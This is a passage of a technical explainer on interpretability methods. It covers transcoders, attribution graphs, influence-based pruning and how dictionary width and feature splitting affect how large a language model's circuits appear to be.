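# Comparing feature circuit sizes across language models: the effects of dictionary width and replacement error

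## Features, dictionaries and attribution graphs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how these networks compute their outputs from their inputs. Researchers look for circuits, which are parts of the model's computation that together produce a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. An attribution graph is one way to present a circuit, using nodes and arrows to show the steps behind one output on one prompt.

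Most nodes in a language model's attribution graph are units of a second network rather than parts of the model itself. Researchers train this second network after the model and choose its size. Comparing node counts between two models' graphs is therefore not a direct test of the natural guess that larger models, which can do more than smaller ones, also have larger circuits.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it in two steps. First, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It maps the vector to a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

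### Neurons and features

Neurons are a natural unit to count because the model's architecture fixes their number, but most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons also appear when concepts have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. A label such as "the neuron for Texas" is therefore usually inaccurate. Neurons are also rarely at exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell which ones the model is using on a given prompt.

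The case against using neurons as the units of a circuit has weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They set everything outside a candidate circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and a circuit built from learned features needs roughly as many units. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons". Using the activations inside the MLP instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

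Subject–verb agreement is a narrow test, though, and the broader evidence is less favourable to neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model for small groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. In one case, when the model has to follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel, six neurons, helped by four that are active almost everywhere, can stand in for all 86,016 neurons in their six layers. But some group accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of held-out prompts, and the share fell to 3.3% for twelve layers or more. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed groups, so neurons might explain more than these figures suggest. Still, the low shares help explain why most circuit work uses learned units.

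A feature is a unit in a trained dictionary that is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one concept. Lindsey and colleagues describe features as "replacement neurons", which fairly describes their role. Some authors call the unit a latent and reserve "feature" for the concept inside the model. The distinction matters for counting, because a graph contains the dictionary's units whether or not they match the model's concepts one for one.

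### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Two kinds of dictionary are in wide use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the model's activations at one place and reconstructs them from a few active features. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, also using a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, stress that the two differ only in their training target.

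An SAE describes the features present before the MLP, and a second SAE can describe those present after it. To connect the two sets of features, a researcher still has to go through the MLP's own neurons and their nonlinearities, and the strength of each connection changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. A researcher who experiments only on that prompt can't tell whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so researchers can read the connection between two features from the dictionary's weights.

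Write $x$ for the input to the MLP at one token, a vector of $d$ numbers. A transcoder with $n$ features first computes how active each feature is, and then adds up what the active features contribute:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is the direction that one feature detects in the input, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result $z$ has $n$ entries, one per feature, and nearly all of them should be zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the vector that one feature writes, and the prediction $\hat{y}$ is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus the constant $b_{dec}$. These equations describe a per-layer transcoder, which writes only to one MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to the outputs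 of later MLPs.

Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts the transcoder to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes the difference between the prediction and the MLP's actual output. The second encourages sparsity by penalizing $\lVert z \rVert_1$, the sum of the activations, which grows as more features fire or fire more strongly. These aims conflict because a transcoder can usually predict the output more accurately if it can use more features at once. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set the trade-off. Some other designs use a different penalty. Others have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations, so the researcher sets the number of active features directly.

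### What the researcher decides

Four quantities describe a finished dictionary:

- Dictionary width is the number of features, either per layer ($n$ above) or in total over all layers.
- The expansion ratio is the width per layer divided by the width of the residual stream, $n/d$.
- L0 is the average number of features active per token, again either per layer or over all layers.
- Reconstruction error is the difference between the true activation and the dictionary's prediction, usually given as a share of the variance.

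Researchers choose a dictionary's width, and therefore its expansion ratio, before training. In *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source library for drawing these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give 32 as a common ratio, though larger ones are also used. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who introduced attribution graphs in their current form in *Circuit Tracing*, trained dictionaries with totals of 300,000 to 10 million features on the same small research model, an 18-layer transformer known as 18L. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) compared Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using transcoders that all have 163,840 features per layer. The bigger models have wider residual streams, so their expansion ratios are lower at this fixed width. Keeping the ratio constant would require wider dictionaries for the bigger models.

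Researchers can adjust L0 through the sparsity penalty. Dunefsky and colleagues trained several transcoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only $\lambda$, to get a range of trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues kept the penalty constant for 18L but raised it for Claude 3.5 Haiku as the dictionaries grew, because L0 would otherwise have grown too. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds over all layers because preliminary work suggested that such values gave readable graphs.

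Researchers who download dictionaries instead of training them still have to choose a sparsity level. In its experiments on Google's Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used, for each layer, the published SAE whose L0 (the number of features active per token) was closest to 100. Because this target applies to each layer separately, many times more features are active per token across the whole model than in the Anthropic dictionaries, even though the two target numbers are similar.

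Reconstruction error depends on the dictionary's width, its sparsity and how long it was trained. The model also has some influence on the error and on L0, since one MLP may be harder to imitate than another. But a model's weights don't determine its dictionary's width, L0 or error, and another team could train a different dictionary on the same model and report different values for all three.

### The local replacement model

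Replacing every MLP in a model with a transcoder gives only a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested such a copy of 18L on prompts that 18L answers correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest dictionary, the copy's most likely next token matched 18L's about half the time. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and build up.

Attribution graphs therefore rest on a corrected version, the local replacement model, which the researcher builds afresh for each prompt:

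1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the true output of every MLP at every token.
2. Run each transcoder on the true input to its MLP and subtract the prediction from the true output. The remainder is the error term, $e = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}$.
3. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the error term, which is now a fixed vector.
4. Freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream) at the values they had in the original run.

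On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, because $\hat{y} + e$ equals the true MLP output by construction, so each layer passes the correct values to the next. The model is called "local" because changing even one word of the prompt would make the stored error terms and attention patterns out of date.

The exact match is no evidence that the dictionary is good, because a transcoder whose features never fired would match just as exactly, with nearly the whole MLP output in the error term. The local replacement model can also match the original model's output without sharing its mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity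 of about 0.8) but became much less similar over further layers.

When attention patterns and normalization denominators are frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function. The input to any feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, each with a definite size.

### Nodes, edges and the "DAG" prompt

An attribution graph is a drawing of those contributions. It has four types of node:

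- Token nodes stand for the words of the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for active features, one node for each feature at each token where it fires, so a feature that fires at two tokens appears twice.
- Error nodes carry the reconstruction error at one layer and token. They have outputs but no inputs, because nothing in the dictionary explains where the error came from.
- Output nodes stand for the likeliest next tokens.

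Edges run from token, feature and error nodes to later feature nodes and to output nodes. The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. In the simplest case, with both features at the same token and no attention in between, $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the vector that the source writes and the direction that the target detects. A source with activation 4 and a dot product of 0.5 gives an edge of weight 2. If attention carries information from one token to another, $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes through the frozen attention heads as well. The incoming edges of a feature sum to the input of its activation function, apart from any constant bias.

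Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organisation. 18L completed the acronym with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as D in first place. These activate features for saying "DAG", which raise the probability of the output token. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of a group's activations in the model and measured the effect on the other groups. Features for saying "DA" followed by some third letter weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

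The simplified drawing is much smaller than the underlying graph. For example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them by hand into one box because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, but they count as three nodes in the underlying graph. Before any simplification, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers first prune the graph to its most influential nodes.

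The word "National" hardly matters in this graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. An attribution graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not how the model computed its attention patterns. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include nodes for attention, an extension developed by the OpenMOSS group.

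Ameisen and colleagues published graphs of the sum 36+59 for both 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose someone draws the two graphs with each model's largest dictionary and finds more feature nodes in Haiku's. Haiku is the more capable model and may well use more intermediate results to compute the sum. But its dictionary also has 30 million features in total, against 10 million for 18L. About 235 of them are active per token over all layers, against 88, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, against 11.5%. The difference in node count could therefore come from the models, the dictionaries or both.

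## How pruning produces a node count

By the size of a circuit, people usually mean the number of nodes left in an attribution graph after pruning, when a program ranks all the nodes by their effect on the output and discards the lowest-ranked ones. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges, so the count depends heavily on the pruning rule.

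### Measuring influence

We can illustrate the whole procedure with an invented graph that has one input token, two features ($f_1$ and $f_2$), two error nodes ($r_1$ and $r_2$) and one output. Feature $f_1$ gets all its input from the token. Feature $f_2$ gets input from $f_1$, the token and $r_1$. The output gets input from both features and from $r_2$.

Ranking features by their direct edges to the output would undervalue any feature that works mainly through other features. The standard algorithm instead adds up paths of every length:

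1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide each edge by the sum of all edges into the same target, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. Call the result $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$.
3. Add up the paths between every pair of nodes: $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.
4. Take the rows of $B$ that belong to output nodes and average them, weighting each by the probability of its output token. This gives one number per node, its influence.

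Suppose the raw edges into $f_2$ are 2.5 from $f_1$, 1.0 from the token and −1.5 from $r_1$. Their absolute values sum to 5, so the shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The full set of shares in the example is:

| Target | from $f_1$ | from $f_2$ | from token | from $r_1$ | from $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

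Each power of $A$ covers paths of one length, with direct edges in $A$, two-step paths in $A^2$, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the model. The longest path in this graph has three edges.

Feature $f_2$ reaches the output only through its direct edge, so its influence is 0.60. Feature $f_1$ has a direct edge of 0.2 and a path through $f_2$ that adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so its influence is 0.50. The token contributes 0.50 through $f_1$ and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 through $f_2$, for a total of 0.62. Error $r_2$ has an influence of 0.20, and error $r_1$ has an influence of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

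If one source pushes a feature up and another pushes it down by the same amount, taking absolute values makes both look influential even though their effects cancel. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero. In the example, this would give $r_1$ no influence and raise $f_1$'s share of $f_2$'s input from 0.5 to 0.71. Both choices are defensible, and they can produce different node counts from the same graph.

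Influence ranks nodes fairly well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge did better than the feature's activation. They also compared the influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of switching off the earlier one, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. These results don't determine where to cut the list, though. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and chose them by hand to keep graphs readable without losing important paths.

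### Where the list ends

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and works down the list, keeping a running total as a share of all influence:

| Node | Influence | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.62 | 30% |
| $f_2$ | 0.60 | 58% |
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 82% |
| $r_2$ | 0.20 | 91% |
| $r_1$ | 0.18 | 100% |

At the default pruning threshold of 0.8, whether $f_1$ is kept depends on the pruning rule. Ameisen and colleagues' published pseudocode keeps nodes while the running share is at most the threshold, so it keeps the token and $f_2$ but drops $f_1$, which would take the total to 82%. The documentation of circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, describes keeping the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold, which includes $f_1$. The same graph therefore has one feature under the published rule and two under the library's. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the two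 rules normally differ by a single node, so the choice between them matters less than which kinds of node are in the list.

The published pseudocode ranks features, tokens and error nodes together and exempts none of them from pruning. The node count therefore includes more than features and is higher than the feature count. A highly ranked error node also uses up part of the threshold that features could otherwise have filled.

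The pseudocode doesn't work as printed, however. Given how it lays out $A$, it multiplies $B$ by the output weights on the wrong side, which would give every node an influence of zero. Even with that corrected, it would discard the output nodes, because they have no influence of their own and so rank last. Anyone who implements it has to make decisions that the pseudocode doesn't settle.

One such decision is whether to rank the tokens. Suppose a program always keeps the token and ranks only the other four nodes. Their influences sum to 1.48, of which $f_2$ and $f_1$ have 1.10, or 74%. Then $f_1$ survives even under the stricter published rule. *circuit-tracer*'s package page for version 0.5.0, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, gives the default thresholds but doesn't specify how the program treats tokens and errors. To compare its counts with someone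 else's, a researcher needs to check the pruning code in graph.py. Counting only the feature nodes in each pruned graph removes part of the problem, but the ranking rule still affects which features survive.

After choosing the nodes, the algorithm prunes the edges between them. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target node's input by that node's influence, then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. The pseudocode doesn't remove nodes at this stage. A program that also deleted features left without edges would report a lower node count.

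### Why longer chains leave more nodes

The five influences in the example sum to 2.10. To see what this number means, imagine walking backwards from the output. At each node, pick one of its sources at random, with a probability equal to that source's share of the input. Stop on reaching a node that has no inputs, which will be a token or an error node. There are five possible walks:

| Walk | Probability | Steps |
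|---|---|---|
| Output → $r_2$ | 0.20 | 1 |
| Output → $f_1$ → token | 0.20 | 2 |
| Output → $f_2$ → $r_1$ | 0.18 | 2 |
| Output → $f_2$ → token | 0.12 | 2 |
| Output → $f_2$ → $f_1$ → token | 0.30 | 3 |

A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. For $f_1$, this is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, as before. Each step of a walk visits one node, so adding up the influences of all the nodes gives the average number of steps. Multiplying the probabilities in the table by the numbers of steps confirms this: the average is 2.10. (If there are several outputs, the same holds once their weights are scaled to sum to 1.)

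Every walk ends at exactly one token or error node, so the influences of those nodes always sum to 1. Features account for the rest of the total influence, which is 1.10 here. When the chains between input and output get longer, the total grows, and all of the increase comes from features. The threshold is a share of this total, so meeting a fixed threshold then requires more influence, and usually more nodes.

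In the extreme case of a single chain, each feature gets all its input from the node before it, so every node has an influence of 1. With four features and a token, a threshold of 0.8 keeps four of the five nodes. With nine features and a token, it keeps eight of ten. The count doubles even if the five extra features only pass the same information along. Real graphs branch, so the relationship is looser, but a dictionary that represents one step of a computation as several features in a row can still raise the count without any change in the model.

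### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores derived from the same matrix measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from input tokens and not from error nodes. In the example it is

$$R = \frac{0.62}{0.62 + 0.20 + 0.18} = 0.62$$

In other words, 62% of backward walks make it all the way to the prompt, and the other 38% end in an error.

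The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs instead. *Circuit Tracing* defines it as the fraction of input edges that come from features or tokens and not from error nodes, weighted by the target's influence on the output. Writing $s_t$ for the influence of target $t$ and $e_t$ for the share of its input that comes from errors, this is

$$C = \frac{\sum_t s_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t s_t}$$

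where the sums run over the nodes that have inputs. The definition leaves one thing open, which is how much weight the output node itself should get, since $B$ gives it no influence. The edge-pruning step in the published pseudocode uses the output's probability, which is 1 in the example. With the same weight here, completeness is

$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.60 \times 0.7 + 0.50 \times 1.0}{1 + 0.60 + 0.50} = \frac{1.72}{2.10} = 0.82$$

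Leaving the output out of the average would give 0.84.

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. If a walk passes through several well-explained features and then ends in an error, completeness counts the good steps as well as the bad one, while the replacement score counts the whole walk as a failure. With the output weighted as above, the two scores have an exact relationship. Let $T$ be the total influence, 2.10 in the example. Then

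$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{T}$$

Of two graphs with the same replacement score, the one with longer chains will therefore have higher completeness, which makes completeness hard to compare between graphs of different depth. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. If the output had the same weight in their calculation, the formula gives a total influence of about 2.0 in the first graph and 2.9 in the second. The per-layer graph loses far more to errors, but its longer chains raise its completeness to nearly the same level.

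### How much the threshold matters

Both scores also apply to a pruned graph, where every discarded node counts as an error. In the example, dropping $f_1$ cuts the replacement score from 0.62 to 0.12 and completeness from 0.82 to 0.45. No single feature would matter that much in a graph of realistic size, but a smaller graph would still explain less.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one acronym prompt at four thresholds:

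| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The largest count is nearly nine times the smallest, even though the model, dictionary and prompt are the same in every row. Ameisen and colleagues don't split these counts by node type. If the program followed the pseudocode, the counts include tokens and error nodes as well as features.

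The count rises steeply because influence has a long tail. The 27 nodes kept at a threshold of 0.7 each account for about 2.6% of all influence on average. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 82 nodes that average about 0.12% each, and raising it to 0.95 adds another 99 that average about 0.05% each. At high thresholds, most of the counted nodes therefore have little individual effect on the output. Two graphs with the same few important features could get very different counts because one has a longer tail.

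The table also gives a rough scale for judging differences between models. Between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, each percentage point adds about eight nodes on average, or 15% of the default count. A 15% difference between two models' counts is therefore about as large as the effect of moving the threshold, which is arbitrary, by one point. Using the same threshold for both models avoids this problem, but it doesn't make the graphs equally complete, because it only ensures that the kept nodes have the same share of each graph's own total influence. One remedy is to compare the whole curve of node counts against completeness.

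This is one prompt, and other graphs may have shorter or longer tails. Across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning could generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing only 20% of completeness. They warn that the exact reduction is sensitive to prompt length.

### Which outputs the graph explains

Every graph starts from a set of output tokens. The library by Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. A model that gives "Austin" a probability of 96% therefore gets a graph with one output node, while a model that gives it 60% may get a graph with ten, which also contains the features behind the other nine tokens.

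In one graph from *Circuit Tracing*, for example, 18L assigns 65% probability to "basketball" after the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph also has output nodes for "golf" (6.6%), "football" (2.1%), "hockey" (0.8%) and several others. Since the algorithm weights outputs by probability, features that support only "hockey" get little weight. They would get more in a model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens. Larger models are often more confident on the same prompt, so this rule could make a smaller model's circuit look bigger just because its probability is more spread out.

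Attributing from a single token in both models would remove this difference, but the graph can still include features that don't separate one possible answer from another. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts where a model must choose between "a" and "an". They suspect that much of the influence passes through features that detect the need for an article and promote both words. A graph drawn from the probability of "an" includes those features. Hanna and colleagues' library can also attribute from the difference between two output scores. A feature that raises both words equally has no direct edge to that difference, so the graph focuses on what separates the two answers. Node counts from the two kinds of graph therefore measure different things, even for the same prompt.

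### Caps on the number of features

Finding the incoming edges of a feature takes a separate backward pass through the model, so a graph with more active features takes more computation to build. To save time on long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build only part of the graph. Their program starts at the output, finds the most influential features so far, computes their incoming edges, and repeats this until it has explored a fixed number of nodes. It treats unexplored features as errors.

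A cap like this limits how many explored features the pruned graph can contain, and it also changes the count because every unexplored feature cuts a chain short. If the program explored only $f_2$ in the small example, walks that reach $f_1$ would stop there. Total influence would fall from 2.10 to 1.60 and the replacement score from 0.62 to 0.12. Pruning $f_1$ would have the same effect, but the cap applies before pruning starts, so no choice of threshold can restore the lost influence.

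The default cap on feature nodes in circuit-tracer depends on the version. The *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* page lists a maximum of 7,500, whereas another copy of the documentation by Hanna and colleagues lists no limit unless the user sets one. Two people who report default settings may therefore have generated different graphs. Hanna and Ameisen used this library for their Qwen-3 graphs, so the cap matters for any node counts taken from them.

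The same cap is also stricter for some models than for others. Suppose a small model has 500 active features per token, summed over all layers, and a larger model with twice as many layers has 1,000. On a 15-token prompt, the small model has 7,500 active features and the larger one has 15,000. With a cap of 7,500, the small model's graph can include all of its active features, but the larger model's graph can include at most half. The larger model's count would then be too low relative to the smaller one's, whereas people usually worry that it is too high.

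### Prompt length and tokenisation

Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, because a feature that fires at five tokens makes five nodes. Pruning removes many, but not always all, of the extra nodes. The same text can also differ in length between two models, because their tokenisers can split it differently. Prompt format can add to the difference. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models both plain text and text formatted as instructions, and the instruction format surrounds the same question with extra tokens where features can fire.

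Tokenisation can also change what the graph explains. 18L's tokeniser marks capital letters with a separate token, so after that marker the model produces the whole of "DAG" in one step, as "dag". Another model's tokeniser might split the acronym into "D" and "AG". A graph of that model's next token would explain only how it chose the "D", and could leave out everything about "Analytics" and "Group". It might well have fewer nodes than 18L's graph, but it would describe an easier task. Models from the same family usually share a tokeniser, which is a good reason to compare sizes within a family. Across families, researchers can choose prompts and answers that both tokenisers split in the same way.

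## How dictionary width changes the count

Pruning can only keep features that the dictionary provides. A concept that has one feature in a narrow dictionary may have several more specific ones in a wide dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting may increase the node count on a single prompt or leave it unchanged, depending on how many of the new features fire together.

Early work found that a larger dictionary can split an existing feature into several or add features for things the smaller one missed, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*,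 Templeton and colleagues (2024) found that a larger dictionary had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent.

### Why a wider dictionary splits features

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate one way that dictionary width changes the count. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one per combination, needs only one. Both can reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary because fewer of its features are active.

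If colour and shape are perpendicular directions of length 1, and every decoder vector also has length 1, the six-feature dictionary uses two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2. The nine-feature dictionary uses one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined features, even though the model in this example has no "blue square" feature.

Representing every combination takes many more features, however. If the shapes also come in three sizes, there are 9 general features and 27 combinations. A fourth attribute with three values raises those numbers to 12 and 81. A narrow dictionary can't hold that many, so it has to keep most of its features general. Widening it lets training replace some of them with combinations.

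Splitting can also make the dictionary more accurate without making it less sparse. When a concept comes in several varieties that never occur together, a separate feature for each can match the activations more closely than one shared feature, and only one of these separate features fires at a time.

Under either cause, the finer features may not correspond to anything in the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space. The points scatter at random within each cluster, so the two clusters are the only structure to find. Yet for penalty weights up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two features. The extra features presumably help by approximating the random scatter.

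### Ten concepts in a wider dictionary

Suppose that one prompt's graph has ten feature nodes, one for each of ten concepts, and that each has 10% of the influence. For simplicity, leave out the token and error nodes. At the default threshold of 0.8, pruning keeps eight nodes. Now a wider dictionary splits each feature into three "children", which together have as much influence as the original. The count depends on how many children fire and how they divide the influence:

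| Effect of the wider dictionary | Active nodes | Kept at 0.7 | Kept at 0.8 | Kept at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Only one child of each concept fires | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| All three fire, with equal influence | 30 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| All three fire, in proportions 70/20/10 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

If the children are mutually exclusive, each concept still has one active node, which gets the whole 10%, so eight nodes pass as before. The children only need to be exclusive at each token. For example, a base64 feature that fires at a token of letters and at a token of digits makes two nodes. After splitting, there are still two nodes, one from the letter feature and one from the digit feature.

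With three equal children, each node has a third of 10% of the influence, so 24 nodes are needed to reach 80%. With unequal children, the ten largest have 7% each, or 70% in total. The next largest have 2% each, so five more bring the total to 80%, and only 15 nodes are needed.

The threshold also matters more when the children are unequal. A 70/20/10 split raises the count by 43% at a threshold of 0.7 and more than doubles it at 0.9, where pruning also keeps ten of the smaller children.

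A wider dictionary can raise, lower or leave unchanged the measured size of the same circuit, depending on how a researcher combines graphs from many prompts. Suppose the same eight concepts remain in the graph for every prompt. A narrow dictionary with one feature per concept uses eight features in total. If a wider dictionary splits each concept into three mutually exclusive features, the total can reach 24, although each graph still has eight. The number of features found in every graph could instead fall from eight to zero, because different prompts use different features.

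These figures assume that the children's influences add up to the original concept's influence. If one child raises the output and another lowers it, the absolute values of their influences would add up to more than the original, and the children would take a larger share of the threshold.

### Do the children fire together?

The average number of active features gives some indication of which case is more common. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 features and the same sparsity penalty throughout. The average number of features active per token rose only about 25%, from 35.2 in the narrowest dictionary to 43.9 in the widest, which was 128 times as wide. Nearly all of that increase had occurred by a width of 6,144. If every original feature had split into just two children that always fired together, the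 number would have roughly doubled.

Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their cross-layer transcoders. As the dictionaries grew, the number of active features per token stayed roughly the same for 18L and fell for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This evidence is weaker because they also trained the larger dictionaries for longer and, for Haiku, raised the sparsity penalty.

The average number of active features can stay stable even when child features fire together. Some concepts may split into several active features while others merge into combinations like "blue square", and the two effects can cancel out. The average also covers all active features, whereas pruning keeps only the influential ones. The effect of dictionary width may therefore differ from one circuit to another.

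Some documented splits are close to mutually exclusive. Makelov and colleagues also studied a task in which GPT-2 Small must identify which of two people receives something. One relevant fact, the position of a name, has only two possible values. According to Shi and colleagues, at least ten features together represented it, and they fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts. Covering the whole task therefore takes many features, but few of them appear in any one graph.

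Other features fire together, like the three for "Digital" in the "DAG" graph. Shi and colleagues describe broader evidence from Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who studied concepts such as days, colours and years in Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents some of these concepts as curves rather than single directions, and dictionaries cover a curve with many features, each most active around one part of it. The dictionaries' accuracy kept improving as Bhalla and colleagues allowed more features, well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which suggests that the features overlap. Most of the dictionaries learned some features for a year's decade and others for its last digit, so a single year can activate several features.

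Narrow dictionaries can also merge features that tend to occur together, an error known as hedging. Shi and colleagues report that hedging gets worse as the dictionary narrows. A wider dictionary may separate the merged features, and both will often fire because they tend to occur together. In this case, one node becomes two because the narrow dictionary had merged two distinct features.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how general the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary are. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but each feature fired on only some of them. Features appeared to become less general as the dictionary grew. Each may still represent something sensible, such as a particular kind of context in which "during" is likely.

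This test covers one word and a few prompts, but it uses the kind of dictionary that researchers build attribution graphs from. It is good evidence that the set of features used across prompts grows with width. It doesn't show that any single prompt's graph grows, because that depends on how many "during" features fire at once.

### Feature absorption

A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. Its main example is the word "short", which would naturally be described by two active features, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". A dictionary can use one fewer active feature by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature, so that the general feature doesn't activate on that word. The general feature then appears to detect words starting with S but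 fails to activate on some of them for no apparent reason.

Shi and colleagues set out the incentive in a formula. Let $p_1$ be the probability that only the general concept is present, and $p_2$ the probability that both concepts are. (The specific concept never occurs alone.) Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the general feature's work that the specific feature takes over when both are present. If each concept has strength 1, the average sparsity penalty is

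$$p_1 + p_2\,(2 - \delta)$$

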